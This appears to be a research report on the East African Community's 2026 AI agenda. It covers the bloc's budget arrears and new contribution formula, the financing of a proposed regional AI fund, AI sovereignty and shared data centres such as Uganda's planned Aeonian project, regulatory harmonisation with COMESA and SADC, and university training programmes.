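These are plans, and EAC countries often don't pay their full contributions. The Standard's *How East African Community's expansion has triggered financial troubles* (2026), an article by a researcher who studies the region, reports that in 2024/25 Somalia paid about half of its contribution, Burundi 19 per cent, the Democratic Republic of the Congo 14 per cent and South Sudan 7 per cent. All eight countries together paid about 58 per cent, and their total debt to the EAC passed $55 million. By April 2026, about two months before the end of the next financial year, they had paid 36.6 per cent of that year's contributions and owed about $90 million in total.

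*EAC Adopts New Funding Model* (Kamanzi, 2026) and New Vision both put the debt at about $89 million in early 2026. Kamanzi adds that the Democratic Republic of the Congo owed about $27 million of it. A rough calculation supports the total. Partner States were due to pay $67.7 million for 2025/26, and a payment rate of 36.6 per cent would leave about $43 million unpaid. Adding the earlier $55 million gives $98 million, which would fall close to the reported figure if some countries had paid off part of their older debts.

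In June, a summary on Africa Confidential's *East African Community* page gave a lower figure of $80 million for the unpaid part of "last year's budget". The Partner States' entire share of one year's budget was smaller than that, so the figure must also include other money, perhaps older debts or donor funds that had not arrived. The safest reading is that the EAC was short of between $80 million and $90 million in the first half of 2026, which is most of a year's budget.

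The shortage has affected the EAC's basic work. The Standard describes large staff cuts, a hiring freeze, cancelled sittings of the regional parliament and a backlog of cases at the regional court. In August, a Tanzanian member of parliament said that regional legislators had reportedly gone six months without pay and allowances. Africa Intelligence's *EAC financial crisis jeopardises major infrastructure projects* (2026) reported in June that several large EAC-backed projects had stopped or slowed.

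New emergencies also compete for the available money. Africa Confidential reported that when health ministers met online in early June to coordinate a response to Ebola in the Congolese province of Ituri, they promised solidarity but did not yet have the funds. An epidemic would take priority over an AI fund, and salaries probably would too.

Donors have filled some of the gaps. The Assembly's *EALA Passes the EAC Supplementary Budget Appropriation Bill for the FY 2025/2026* reports a committee's complaints that development partners were financing 88 per cent of an extra $4.74 million, and that the committee was approving some spending after the event. The money covered pandemic response, trade, fisheries, climate projects and young entrepreneurs, and EASTECO was due to receive some of it. The EAC can evidently pass donors' money to small innovation programmes even when its members are behind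 with their payments.

### South Sudan's debt

Kim Gai, who represents South Sudan in the regional parliament, told Eye Radio that the country had not paid its contributions for three years and owed about $21 million. He said the heads of state had agreed to cancel half of this, which left a little over $10 million. The deal did not cover the $7.2 million contribution for 2025/26, which the government still had to pay.

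These amounts come to about $17.7 million. *South Sudan's EAC debt could rise to 24 million dollars, lawmaker warns* (Atem, 2026) reports Gai's higher figure, which makes sense if he was adding another missed year at about the same rate.

In an earlier Eye Radio report, Chang (2026) wrote that Kenya's president, William Ruto, had announced the cancellation of $21 million of South Sudan's debt. Chang also described a 50 per cent waiver, which would mean South Sudan owed $42 million. But three unpaid years at about $7 million each come to $21 million, so Gai's version is much more likely. Ruto or Chang probably gave the total debt as the amount cancelled.

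The heads of state offered the waiver to every country with arrears. According to SONNA, Somalia's state news agency, they gave governments two years from 7 March 2026 to pay the other half. The offer may bring in money that the EAC would never otherwise have collected, but it also means that countries that paid on time have paid more than those that waited. A government deciding whether to contribute to a new AI fund could reasonably expect similar forgiveness later, unless the fund's rules ruled that out.

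Gai suggested that South Sudan pay every quarter, as he said Rwanda does, to keep each bill small. Quarterly payments would also suit the regional fund. A government that has trouble finding $2 million at once might manage $100,000 every three months for five years, though the fund's manager could commit only the money that had already arrived.

At the Kigali conference, South Sudan's ICT minister told his colleagues to judge progress by delivery. Like many of the other ministers who endorsed the fund, he does not control his country's treasury.

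### The new contribution formula

In March 2026, the heads of state changed how they divide the Partner States' share of the budget. Under the formula they had adopted in 2023, the eight countries split 65 per cent of it equally and paid the other 35 per cent according to economic strength. Since 1 July 2026, each of these parts has been 50 per cent. The measure of strength is average output per person over the previous five years, according to both Kamanzi and The Standard. (New Vision's reference to the size of each economy is probably a simplification.)

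Kamanzi estimates that Kenya would pay about 30 per cent of the part based on economic strength, Uganda and Tanzania about 15 per cent each, and Rwanda about 12 per cent. This leaves about 28 per cent for the other four Partner States. The table applies these percentages to both formulas, using the $67.7 million that the Partner States owed for 2025/26. The results are rough because the EAC Secretariat calculates the final shares.

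| Country | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $12.6 million | $14.4 million |
| Tanzania and Uganda, each | $9.1 million | $9.3 million |
| Rwanda | $8.3 million | $8.3 million |
| Burundi, DR Congo, Somalia and South Sudan, average | $7.2 million | $6.6 million |

Under the old formula, the estimated average bill for the four poorest members is $7.2 million, the same as Gai's figure for South Sudan, which suggests that the estimates are reasonable. The new formula lowers their average bill by less than $600,000, or about 8 per cent. That is a fairer division, but an 8 per cent cut will not lead a country that was paying 7 or 14 per cent of its contribution to pay in full. Conflict and weak public finances matter more than the size of the bill in South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and The Standard's author also suspects that some governments doubt the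 value of membership.

Penalties might do more to get countries to pay. The heads of state told the Council of Ministers to finish a list of sanctions for countries in arrears, and they agreed that the Secretariat would not hire senior staff from those countries. The EAC has also started to withhold positions. South Sudan was next in line to choose the secretary general, according to The Standard, but the post went to a Tanzanian. Uganda's president became chair ahead of Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

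*Tanzania clears EAC contributions* (Said, 2026) reported on 27 August that Tanzania had paid its entire contribution for 2026/27, less than two months into the financial year. James Millya, the deputy foreign minister, confirmed the payment in parliament and said that late payment by other members remained a major problem. Tanzania was already one of the three reliable contributors, with Kenya and Uganda, so its payment shows that the new formula has not discouraged it from paying, but is little evidence of how the countries that were behind will respond.

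There were few signs of wider improvement in the autumn. The Citizen reported that the speakers of the national parliaments and the regional assembly met in Arusha on 3 October and agreed to press their governments and finance ministries for the missing money. Two weeks later, Africa Intelligence's *New wave of turmoil paralyses East African Community* (2026) concluded that the EAC had failed to repair its finances and that its most active members were now quarrelling.

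### What late payment would do to the fund

The eight governments would need $4 million a year to provide the hypothetical fund's $20 million of first-loss grants over five years. That is an average of $500,000 per country, and about 6 per cent of what they are supposed to pay the EAC in 2026/27. Their combined economy is more than $300 billion, so lack of money is a weak excuse for the group as a whole, although it may be a valid one for South Sudan or Somalia.

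A first-loss layer protects investors only if the money has been paid in. If the eight governments promise $20 million but pay at the 36.6 per cent rate reported for 2025/26, the fund receives $7.3 million. If it then loses $30 million, as in the earlier example, the grants cover $7.3 million and the development bank has to absorb $22.7 million, more than three-quarters of its loan. Private investors still lose nothing in this calculation, but a bank that foresaw such a loss would lend less, charge more or refuse.

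A cautious bank would therefore ask governments to put their grants in a separate account before it lent anything. The EAC would have to keep that account apart from its ordinary budget, because it cannot pay its legislators and would be tempted to borrow from the account. It would also have to decide how to treat a country that pays nothing. Excluding that country's companies would protect the contributors but punish entrepreneurs for their finance ministry's decision.

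The fund could also start with fewer members. The EAC Treaty allows "variable geometry", under which some Partner States may move ahead with a project before the others. If Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda split the $20 million equally, each would pay $5 million, or $1 million a year for five years. Investors would probably trust a promise from those four more than one from all eight. The drawback is political, because the declaration presents the fund as a project for the whole region, and the countries left out generally have the least money for research.

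### Earlier funds and other possible contributors

Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda ran the East African Development Bank together during the first Community. The bank survived the Community's break-up in 1977 and still lends from its headquarters in Kampala, and Rwanda is now also a shareholder. The Standard describes the same four countries as paying the EAC on time, at least occasionally in Rwanda's case. The bank already has staff who can assess and recover loans, so it would be an obvious candidate to manage the regional fund or provide the middle layer, but none of the reports from Kigali mentions it.

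The EAC Partnership Fund, by contrast, pools donors' contributions to support the Community's programmes. It does not try to earn a return or attract private investors, so it would be a closer model for research grants than for investments in companies. EAC officials have also discussed an infrastructure development fund for many years, and discussions about the regional AI fund could easily last as long.

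The other Kigali declaration, the continental one of April 2025, included a much larger plan. The NUS Centre for International Law's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law News Update* (2025) lists a $60 billion Africa AI Fund among its commitments and counts 54 signatories: 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development. PC Tech Magazine's *Africa Declaration of Artificial Intelligence Launched to Drive Continental Governance and Innovation* used firmer language, reporting that the declaration "announced the establishment" of the fund. The New Times, reporting on the speech by Crystal Rugege, who presented the text for the organisers, wrote of "ambitions to raise" the money.

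Rugege's wording is the most reliable of the three, as she was describing her own side's plan. None of these reports names a contributor or a sum that anyone had paid. The same was true of the EAC's fund a year later. The $60 billion is about 540 times the EAC's annual budget. The signatories could announce a number that large without paying anything. The East African ministers were more careful in this respect, since they seem to have promised no amount.

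A government acting alone can move faster. In November 2026, Morocco announced plans for a fund of 2.5 billion dirhams ($256 million) to back start-ups and help the country develop its own AI, according to *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups* (Whitehead, 2026). The fund is still only a plan, but Morocco has named an amount, and one finance ministry can decide whether to pay it. The fund would be more than twice the EAC's annual budget. If Kenya or Rwanda set up something similar, its government might see less reason to put money into a regional fund it did not control.

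Outside money is the most likely way to get the regional fund started. The United Arab Emirates is backing a $1 billion initiative to help African countries use AI in education, agriculture and infrastructure (Njaaga, *UAE commits $1 billion to AI projects in Africa*). The AI 10 Billion Initiative of the African Development Bank and UNDP is another possible source. Neither initiative has a reported connection to the EAC's fund, and the EAC would need to submit a proposal with a budget, a manager and a list of projects before the backers of either would consider funding it.

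The Partner States would still have to contribute something. Donors and development banks generally want evidence that governments care about a project, and a payment is better evidence than a resolution. Even $500,000 from each of the eight would give the fund $4 million, enough for 400 grants of the size that COYWA awarded in Kigali. This modest start would not pay for a data centre, but development banks could see which governments pay on time.

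## AI sovereignty, shared computing and common rules

AI sovereignty means a state's or region's control over the data, models, computers and rules that its use of AI depends on. The ministers in Kigali used the term without defining it. *Artificial Intelligence for a Resilient, Inclusive and Innovative East Africa* (Sibomana, Mukanyiligira and colleagues, 2026), the official conference proceedings, contains the full declaration. In the resolution on sovereignty, the ministers promise to promote local datasets, AI models in African languages, local cloud infrastructure, and technology that will "ensure African ownership of data and AI systems". Other resolutions cover shared computing and common rules. The declaration sets no sums or dates for any of them.

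AI sovereignty can mean ownership or, more broadly, control. A Kenyan hospital can own its patient records and still depend on an American company to process them. With a good law and a competent regulator, a government can control how a foreign-owned data centre handles those records. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's ICT minister, used the broader sense at the conference. She wanted East African countries to keep control of their data, their regulation and the economic value that AI creates.

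### Data, models, compute and rules

To control its data, a country has to decide who may collect, copy and use it, and be able to enforce the decision. Keeping the data at home does not guarantee that control. Malcolm Kijirah, who handles government affairs for Microsoft in Kenya, told the delegates to distinguish data residency (where the data sits), localisation (a legal duty to keep it in the country) and sovereignty (whose law governs it). Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order an American company to hand over data that it stores abroad. Records on such a company's server in Nairobi would therefore be resident in Kenya but not wholly under Kenyan control. The distinction is sound, though Microsoft has a commercial interest in loose localisation rules.

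Complaints about dependence often include the claim that 98 per cent of African data is processed abroad. iAfrica called this an estimate in its article on the declaration, and Amonimo (2025), in *Uganda to Power Africa's Digital Future with Sovereign AI Supercomputer*, had already used it in September 2025. Neither article cites a study or a method, or explains whether "data" means bank records, phone videos or all data. Both discuss Uganda's planned Aeonian data centre, so the figure may come from that project's publicity. Someone may also have inferred it from Africa's tiny share of the world's data-centre capacity, which would be a mistake, since a continent with 1 per cent of the capacity could still process most of its own data if it produced little. Most of the processing probably does happen elsewhere, but an unsourced figure is no basis for deciding how much capacity to build.

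Controlling a model means being able to test it, change it and run it without anyone's permission. East Africa has made some progress towards this by adapting foreign models. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, built a Kiswahili model called UlizaLlama on top of Meta's Llama, and Sunbird AI in Uganda built Sunflower, which covers more than 30 Ugandan languages, on a Chinese model. Both underlying models are "open-weight", so anyone can download them. The East African groups can keep using their copies if Meta or the Chinese developer changes its plans, but they depend on foreign companies for better models to build on.

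Audace Niyonkuru, founder of the Rwandan language-data company Digital Umuganda, told the conference that language technology for Africa is hard to build partly because many of the continent's languages have little written material and no standard spelling. According to Sibomana and colleagues, a panel on his company's Kinyarwanda dataset also complained that there were no dedicated laboratories to test the accuracy of the resulting models. Such a laboratory would cost far less than a supercomputer and would let governments check a model's quality themselves instead of relying on the seller's claims.

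Compute is the weakest layer. Speakers in Kigali put Africa's data-centre capacity, measured by the electricity the centres can draw, at about 0.4 gigawatts and expected demand to reach 1.5 to 2.2 gigawatts by 2030. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but less than 1 per cent of its data-centre capacity. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts about 256 data centres on the continent, 19 of them in Kenya, against 540 in the United Kingdom. These counts give a converted office the same weight as a huge campus, and most of the buildings hold ordinary servers. The shortage of AI chips is worse. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) finds that all the GPUs in Africa amount to less than one campus planned in the United Arab Emirates.

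Controlling compute would require steady electricity, the ability to buy new chips, and machines that a local institution owns or can reliably use. No East African company makes advanced AI chips, and the US government can restrict their export. Electricity is also scarce, and almost 600 million Africans have none at home. But a few places have more power than their grids can carry, and developers are interested in those.

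Governments already have the most power in rule-making, because they can regulate a foreign company that serves their citizens wherever its computers are. To do this, they need a law, a regulator with enough technical staff to inspect a system, and a market large enough that companies would rather comply than leave. A small state may lack such a market, which is the best reason for EAC members to act together on rules, even if the EAC never builds a data centre.

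### The case for pooling

The argument for shared compute is that a data centre costs a lot before it serves anyone, that no Partner State has enough demand to fill a large one, and that eight governments building separately would each pay for the same things. Sharing depends on the states agreeing where to put the machines, whose data may cross which border, and how to split the cost.

The claim about cost is well supported. IFC, the World Bank Group's arm for private investment, planned to invest up to $100 million in ten small data centres run by Raxio, whose target markets include Uganda, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The ten would cost $293 million and have a combined capacity of 13.5 megawatts, an average of about $29 million and 1.35 megawatts each. Every site needs a power connection, backup generators, cooling, fibre and guards, and a larger site spreads their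 cost over more machines.

The cost of chips rises roughly in proportion to the number bought, and they go out of date in a few years whether or not anyone uses them. Much of the saving from a shared AI centre would therefore come from keeping the chips busy. For example, a Tanzanian university could use them in the weeks when a Kenyan company does not.

National demand looks small in most of the region. Uganda's first data centre open to all network operators started in October 2021 with 500 kilowatts and plans to expand in stages, according to *Raxio Data Centers* by MIGA, the World Bank Group's political risk insurer. Burundi and South Sudan would struggle to fill a large AI centre. Kenya's demand is less clear. Its presidency has announced a 100-megawatt data centre, to run on geothermal power, with the Emirati company G42. If Kenya could fill a large site by itself, pooling would appeal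 least to Kenya, the customer the other countries need most.

A shared regional centre would have to compete with foreign cloud companies, although supporters usually compare it with eight national centres. A Ugandan start-up that needs 1,000 GPU hours can rent them from a foreign company without paying any fixed costs up front. The regional centre would have to match that price or offer something else, such as a guarantee that health records stay in East Africa. Otherwise it would need a subsidy, and the Partner States already have trouble paying their dues. The East African Business Council is right that combined demand would make investment more viable, but customers would still have to prefer the regional service.

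Some duplication is also worth having. If every Partner State ran its hospital software in the same building, a single failed power line could stop all of it, so a sensible regional system would have at least two sites. Training a model is easier to share because it can usually wait a few hours and run anywhere with a decent connection. UNDP's timbuktoo programme has instead spread computing across small "AI Compute Nodes" on renewable micro-grids in Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa.

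### Would the states agree?

Uganda's government is competing with its neighbours for data centres. *Uganda national green data center strategy and guidelines*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, notes the efforts of Kenya and South Africa to attract new technology and argues that Uganda can "leapfrog its competitors". Environmental arguments will not easily settle the choice between Kenya and Uganda. Kenya has its geothermal plan, and *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* estimates that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs would emit 1,964 tons of carbon dioxide a year there, compared with 14,330 in Bangladesh. Uganda could make a similar case because of its hydroelectric dams on the Nile.

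Monica Musenero, Uganda's science minister, urged the conference to approach AI with the ambition of the region's Standard Gauge Railway and the East African Crude Oil Pipeline. These examples are less encouraging than she intended, because Kenya and Tanzania built separate modern railways from their own ports, and Kenya's stopped well short of the Ugandan border. Uganda also considered a pipeline route through Kenya before choosing Tanzania in 2016. Still, the pipeline suggests that two governments and some foreign companies can build something large together when each expects to profit. That is a more realistic model for a data centre than agreement among all eight member states.

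The laws on personal data also differ. Kenya and Uganda passed theirs in 2019, Rwanda in 2021 and Tanzania in 2022. Kenya lets companies send personal data abroad if they can show proper safeguards, though a minister can require some kinds of processing to take place inside the country. Rwanda requires companies to get the regulator's authorisation to store personal data abroad, and Tanzania has a permit system for transfers. If a shared centre in Uganda were to train a tuberculosis model on scans from Nairobi, Kigali and Dar es Salaam, its managers would have to satisfy three foreign regulators as well as their own, and one refusal would leave a gap in the training data. The ministers resolved to harmonise the rules on data, but until they do, a shared centre may be legally unable to use some of the data it is meant to process.

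The war in eastern Congo is a harder obstacle. M23 rebels captured the region's two largest cities, Goma and Bukavu, in early 2025. UN investigators have repeatedly reported that Rwandan troops support the rebels, which Rwanda denies. The Congolese and Rwandan governments signed a peace agreement in Washington in June 2025, but a separate African peace process was still running in 2026. In *Statement by His Excellency Hon. William Samoei Ruto*, Ruto (2026) told the EAC's heads of state that the African Union's mediator had presented a progress report in February. A Congolese official would have good reason to refuse to keep voter rolls or health records in a centre that Rwanda hosted or helped to run.

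The proceedings list ministers from Kenya, Rwanda, South Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda as speakers at the ministerial session, and none from Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo or Somalia. This is weak evidence of disagreement, since governments could send other representatives and delegates came from all eight countries. But it means that no Congolese minister made a public statement in Kigali about sharing data or computers with Rwanda.

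Pooling could still work on a smaller scale. One of the conference panels recommended classifying data by sensitivity instead of keeping all of it within the country. Photographs of diseased cassava leaves and recordings of volunteers reading Kiswahili would do little harm if shared with a neighbouring country, and researchers need to combine this kind of data most. Two or three governments that trust each other could start by sharing such data and renting computers, then decide whether they use the computers enough to justify buying some.

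### Uganda's Aeonian project

Aeonian is a planned 100-megawatt data centre on 80 acres near the Karuma hydropower plant in northern Uganda. Its backers call it sovereign, although many of its main parts would come from abroad. Amonimo describes six modules of 15 megawatts each and a 10-megawatt supercomputer named USIO, which would use Nvidia's GB300 chips. The first phase would consist of the supercomputer and one module, totalling 25 megawatts.

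USIO would be fifty times as large as the Raxio centre near Kampala was when it opened. A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws about 135 kilowatts, so USIO might hold around 4,400 chips after allowing for the power used by cooling. In about two weeks, it could supply the 1.5 million GPU hours that the organisers of the Nairobi AI Forum promised to 130 innovators. It would still be small by industry standards. Vantage's planned Frontier campus in Texas has a design capacity of 1,400 megawatts.

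The developer is Synectics Technologies. Press reports do not name its shareholders or indicate whether Uganda's government will own any of the project. An iAfrica article mentions a build-operate-transfer arrangement for the project's AI training centre, but not for the supercomputer. Under such an arrangement, a private company builds and runs a facility for a set period and then hands it over, so Uganda could end up owning the training centre but not the supercomputer.

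The cost is also unclear. Odeny (2025) gives $1.2 billion for the first phase, while Citizen Digital's *Ksh.157.2B Data Center to be built in Uganda* gives the same amount for the data centre without limiting it to a phase. If $1.2 billion covers all 100 megawatts, each megawatt costs $12 million, little more than half the cost per megawatt of Raxio's ordinary data centres, which is hard to believe for a building full of expensive AI chips. If it covers only the first 25 megawatts, each costs $48 million, which is more plausible, but the complete site would then need much more money.

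Amonimo gives a lower total of $720 million. According to another iAfrica article, a competitor, Cassava Technologies, has pledged up to that amount for its own Nvidia-equipped data centres in five African countries. The two projects had similar publicity at about the same time, and Amonimo probably mixed them up. None of these reports names a bank or investor that has committed a specific sum to Aeonian. iAfrica mentions support from "European development agencies" but does not identify them.

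Nvidia seems to be a supplier and technical partner. Reporters list it with Schneider Electric, which would provide the power and cooling systems, and MDCS.AI, which is helping to build the supercomputer. There is no sign that Nvidia has invested in the project or would run it. A chip company benefits from appearing in such announcements even if the customer never raises the money, so the mention of Nvidia is weak evidence that the project will go ahead.

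The electricity supply is more certain. Uganda commissioned the 600-megawatt Karuma plant in September 2024. It cost $1.7 billion, and China's Exim Bank lent 85 per cent of that, according to Chambers' *Energy and Infrastructure M&A* (2025). At full size, Aeonian would use a sixth of the plant's capacity. The developers plan to take surplus power before it enters the transmission network, so in the short term they would not compete with households. If Uganda later builds the lines to carry that power to towns, the government may regret a long contract with a data centre.

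In September 2025, Synectics expected a three-year project to begin rolling out by the middle of 2026. In January, China's state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that operations should start later in the year, and after the Kigali declaration iAfrica expected a phased start from late 2026. None of these reports describes a working computer at Karuma.

A more modest Ugandan project gives an idea of how long such work takes. Managers from Centenary Group, a banking group, inspected land in Masaka for a data centre in February 2022. PC Tech Magazine's *Centenary Group's Tier III Data Centre Cleared to Launch in September* reported that the facility had taken three years, with construction finished and only final adjustments left. Synectics planned to have its supercomputer running little more than a year after its launch event, so a delay into 2027 or later would not be surprising.

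### Does a site at home count as sovereign?

*Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Hung, Adan and colleagues, 2026) examines 46 African projects worth $12.7 billion that companies and governments announced between 2019 and 2025. Capital and physical infrastructure made up 73 per cent of the funding, but a small number of global technology companies kept control of the computing. The paper concludes that infrastructure is necessary but not sufficient for real power over AI. "Necessary" may be too strong, because a country without data centres can still regulate the companies that serve it. The rest of the finding fits what is known about Aeonian.

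Foreign chips are probably the least serious foreign dependence. If Nvidia stopped selling to Uganda in 2028, the machines already at Karuma would keep working for years, although repairs and upgrades would become difficult. Almost every country buys its AI chips from abroad, so a definition of sovereignty that required domestic chips would exclude nearly all of them. Foreign money matters more, depending on its form. A lender usually leaves decisions to the borrower as long as the payments arrive, while a majority shareholder can decide who uses the computers and at what price. If the owner rented all of USIO to a bank in London, Ugandan researchers would be unable to use it.

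Uganda could protect itself with a contract that reserves a share of the GPU hours for local users at a fixed price, applies Ugandan law to all data on the site and gives Uganda the right to inspect the site. Bill Faruki, who runs the AI company MindHyve.ai, suggested in Kigali that public institutions ask any supplier whether it can explain its system's outputs, whether it trains on local data and whether an outsider can audit its decisions. These questions would apply equally to a foreign model running at Karuma. A site with foreign chips, loans and models can reasonably count as sovereign if a local institution decides who uses it and under what law. The published accounts of Aeonian do not establish that a local institution would have that control.

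### Offers from abroad

African leaders have become more interested in such projects. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) describes a shift from AI ethics and start-up support towards cloud infrastructure, sovereign data and regional computing, which were prominent at a summit in Nairobi in May. Most of these governments will need outside money.

The UAE is one possible source, through the $1 billion initiative on uses of AI that Njaaga reported. It also has an interest in the region's compute through G42. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* describes a $1 billion geothermal data centre in Kenya, backed by G42 and Microsoft, as under development. An offer like this can bring chips and engineers quickly, but one foreign state could end up paying for the AI services while one of its national companies supplies the computers they run on.

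The World Bank's Eastern Africa Regional Digital Integration Project finances work by the EAC and by governments including those of Somalia and South Sudan. It aims to extend broadband links across borders and make it easier for data and digital services to cross them. The project would not provide a supercomputer, but South Sudan could make little use of a shared one without a good connection and a legal way to send data to it. The money comes with the Bank's conditions and procurement rules, and some of it may be debt. Even so, networks and common rules remain useful whoever later supplies the chips, so this support creates less dependence than a complete package from one country. A government that also wants computing capacity should probably have the connections and data law in place before it signs a contract for computers.

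### Risk-based regulation

The ministers also resolved to promote "risk-based regulatory frameworks", in which the legal rules for an AI system get stricter the more harm it could do. A program that recommends songs might face no special rules. A chatbot might have to tell users they are talking to a machine. A program that helps decide who gets a loan or a hospital bed would need testing, records of its decisions and a person responsible for its mistakes. The European Union's AI Act works roughly this way, and an EU official described it to the delegates in Kigali.

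A panel on ethics at the conference recommended compulsory transparency and audits in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, education and justice, and clear rules on who is responsible when a system causes harm. The panellists had not settled whether the developer or the institution using the system should be responsible. The question is important in East Africa, where the developer will often be overseas and the user will be a local clinic that cannot examine the program.

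Sorting AI systems by risk lets a small regulator concentrate on the few that could do serious damage. But classifying systems and checking that companies have done what they claim both require specialists whom governments struggle to hire. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u argue against copying the European model. The EAC could use risk levels without adopting the rest of the European system, perhaps starting with a short list of high-risk uses and adding to it later.

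National policies are at different stages. Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy in 2023, and a speaker from the country's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution told the conference about its AI Scaling Hub, which tries to turn pilots into working services. Kenya published a strategy for 2025 to 2030 and has gone further towards regulation, with a draft AI law already tabled. In Uganda, an official interviewed in Dailymotion's *Hydropower to fuel Africa's first AI supercomputing facility in Uganda* expected a national strategy by the end of the financial year. Until then, the country was relying on its laws on data protection, computer misuse and electronic transactions.

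The declaration's first resolution is that states should align their national policies with the EAC AI Strategy. Uganda can do this fairly easily if it is still drafting. Kenya may have to amend a bill its legislators are already debating, or persuade the other member states to follow its version. Since Kenya is the region's largest technology market, companies may treat its law as the regional standard whatever the EAC decides.

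### The parallel COMESA framework

The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a trade bloc of 21 states, is working on its own AI rules. *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in July that consultations on national AI strategies would begin with Kenya and Zambia and aim to harmonise policies, standards and regulations. COMESA also consulted officials in Malawi and plans to produce model guidelines and regulatory frameworks that suit countries at different levels of digital development. It was still developing them at the time of Waitathu's *Comesa member States moot harmonised AI framework*.

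Six of the eight EAC countries, all except South Sudan and Tanzania, belong to COMESA. Tanzania belongs instead to the Southern African Development Community (SADC), which has also begun a regional AI strategy and regulatory framework, according to Daily News' *Sadc develops regional AI strategy* (2026). The Democratic Republic of the Congo belongs to all three organisations. A company that sells a credit-scoring program in Kinshasa could eventually have to consider Congolese law and three regional frameworks.

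This need not cause much trouble if COMESA and SADC produce templates that governments can adapt. Problems would arise if the EAC made its rules binding and defined high-risk systems differently. Companies would then tend to follow the strictest definition or avoid the smaller markets. The three organisations could prevent this by agreeing on the same risk categories and the same test for moving personal data across borders. Kenyan officials are well placed to compare the drafts because they take part in both the EAC's work and COMESA's.

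## Training and university programmes under the declaration

Training is the part of the Kigali agenda that has funding, an organiser and dated decisions. By early December 2026, the organisers had completed one AI competition and awarded sixteen start-up grants. Ministers had approved a network of universities and an introductory AI course, but no report named a university that was teaching the course or leading the network in its country. A second competition, meant to reach 20,000 people, had opened but had no published results. Most of this work began before the declaration, and Germany pays for much of it.

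### The AI alliance and its budget

The EAC AI Alliance is a programme to train people, support research and help write regional AI policy. It originated at a Sectoral Council meeting in Dar es Salaam in June 2024, almost two years before the declaration. According to EAC (2024), ministers there wanted to consult governments and others about an alliance for digital skills, and IUCEA, EASTECO and GIZ held a workshop that August to design it. In December, Germany committed €64 million to the EAC over three years. Kampala Post's *EAC Secures €64 Million from Germany to Bolster Regional Integration* (2024) lists €36 million of this under economic development, which includes trade infrastructure and training for women in health professions as well as digital skills and AI research.

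The alliance's own budget is much smaller. GIZ's *East African Digital Skills, AI Research and Innovation Alliance* puts it at €5 million for the current phase. GIZ carries out the project for Germany's development ministry, BMZ, while IUCEA and EASTECO coordinate it.

GIZ chose Axum Earth Kenya, a small Nairobi company, from fourteen bidders for a €641,600 contract, according to the agency's contract notice, *Support for the implementation of the EAC Regional AI Alliance*. From December 2025 to December 2027, the company is to help IUCEA set up the university network and advise on access to data and computers. It will also design microcredentials (short courses that end in a certificate), arrange training for lecturers and support work on the EAC's AI policy. The contract therefore buys advice and coordination, not computers or scholarships. GIZ's project page does not break down the other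 €4.4 million or so.

The policy work is slightly awkward for governments that want AI sovereignty, since a foreign donor is paying for advice on their rules. Ministers asked for a regional policy in 2024, and they decide what to adopt. But to reject the contractor's recommendations, they would need their own experts to propose an alternative.

### How a university becomes a national node

IUCEA is building the network from "nodes", universities that each act as the centre for their country. A node would do research, help with new courses, train staff and share what it learns (IUCEA, 2026). IUCEA opened a competitive call for nodes on 30 March in Kigali, and universities had until 15 May to apply. iAfrica reported that applicants had to commit expertise and could expect access to shared resources and training in return. None of the accounts of the call includes a promise of a fixed sum for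 each node, so universities may have to pay for their lecturers' time.

IUCEA launched the network at its annual conference in Nairobi on 29 July. In its press release, IUCEA (2026) says members will pool expertise and infrastructure, but does not name the chosen nodes. Ministers approved the network's "establishment and operationalisation" in October, according to The Observer. IUCEA now has the authority it needs, but it still has to announce the nodes and agree with each one on its role and who will pay.

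The organisers hope the network will grow into an East African centre of excellence in AI, according to IUCEA's *East Africa Takes a Defining Step toward a Regional AI Network* (2026). This may or may not be the centre for emerging technologies in the declaration. East Africa already has a Centre of Excellence for ICT with a master's programme, which an earlier German project supported. Expanding that centre would probably be cheaper than founding another.

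### What ministers decided in October

The Sectoral Council took four decisions on AI education at its October session. The table gives each one and the next step.

| Item | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| University network | Approved | IUCEA announces the nodes and starts joint work |
| AI module for all undergraduates | Approved; states told to "consider" adding it to degrees | IUCEA writes a framework for introducing it; governments and universities decide whether to teach it |
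| AI certification benchmarks for Kiswahili | Ordered | Somebody drafts them; The Observer does not name an institution |
| Three documents on AI in teacher education | Endorsed | Governments and teacher colleges adopt or adapt them |

IUCEA invited experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society to review a draft of the module in a three-hour session on 15 July, according to IUCEA's *Stakeholder engagement session for AI Foundation Module* (2026). Ministers approved the module only three and a half months later. It is meant for students of every subject, which makes it harder to introduce than a new computer science course. A university with 20,000 undergraduates would need many lecturers who can teach it, and each faculty would have to find room in its timetable. Universities in Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo would also need a French version. IUCEA's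 framework will have to deal with these problems, and The Observer gives no deadline for the framework.

The module will join several other AI courses and certificates. In December 2025, IUCEA signed a two-year agreement with MindHYVE.ai to offer AI learning tools to more than 170 universities. Quenum (2025), in *IUCEA and MindHYVE.ai Launch Two-Year Programme to Build Regional AI Skills*, reports that the agreement includes 50 certified courses and AI literacy credentials issued jointly with a Californian institute. The alliance is also developing microcredentials, and the AI competition offers certificates. Employers would have trouble judging the value of each.

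Ministers resolved in Kigali to harmonise curricula, certification and accreditation. Panellists at a regional education conference in August also called for common standards and quality checks across AI training, according to EAC-Germany's *From AI Ambition to Implementation* (2026). For certificates from different countries to be equivalent, students would have to pass comparable exams as well as follow a shared syllabus.

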